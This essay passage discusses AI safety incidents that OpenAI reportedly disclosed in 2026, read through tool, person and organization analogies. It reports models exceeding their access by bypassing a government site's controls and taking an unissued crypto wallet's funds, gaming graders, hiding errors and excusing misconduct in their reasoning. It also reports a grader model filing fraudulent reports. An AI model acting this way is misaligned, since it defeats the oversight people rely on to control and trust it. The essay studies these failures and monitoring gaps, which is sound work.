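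The misbehavior OpenAI disclosed in 2026 seems to support that point. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) reports that the company published six accounts of unexpected or concerning behavior in September. The models involved were unreleased. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, they hid errors and misused credentials, among other things, during training and evaluation. Someone waiting for a defective product to reach customers would have missed these incidents. By mid-October the list had grown to 19 cases.

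Yet thinking of AI as a tool can also lead to a good explanation, if one asks what the training rewarded. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on an earlier incident, the Hugging Face break-in. Bengio thinks the automatic scoring program rewarded successful cheating whenever it didn't detect it, which made such cheating more likely the next time. In one of the later cases, a model got around a government website's access controls to download data, and the automatic grader didn't consistently treat this as a problem. OpenAI responded as an engineer would, by cutting its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, improving the grading and extending its monitoring.

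The models' written reasoning looks more human. The model that took the government data wrote several times about whether its actions were ethical, then carried on. Another used money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. Its reasoning included the question of whether it had permission, followed by the claim that the money was "effectively abandoned". People justify their actions to themselves in much the same way, so someone who thinks of AI as a person would know to look for excuses as well as open defiance. But they might also be reassured when a model raised the ethical question, which would have been a mistake in these cases.

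This list doesn't show how often AI agents misbehave. It contains only cases that OpenAI noticed and chose to publish, and nobody has counted the times an agent had a similar opportunity to misbehave and didn't. The three models were also applied to these cases in hindsight.

Someone who thinks of AI as an organization would ask who was checking the agents, and whether those checks could be trusted. OpenAI often used one AI model to grade another, and in October 2026 one of its graders tried to submit fraudulent reports of what it had found. The company was also slow to discover what its agents had done. The four cases it added in mid-October all dated from June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September. This delay is a problem for the reassuring side of Grace's comparison. Corporate wrongdoing often comes out because an employee talks. These agents left a written record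 of their reasoning, but it was no use as a warning until someone at OpenAI read it.
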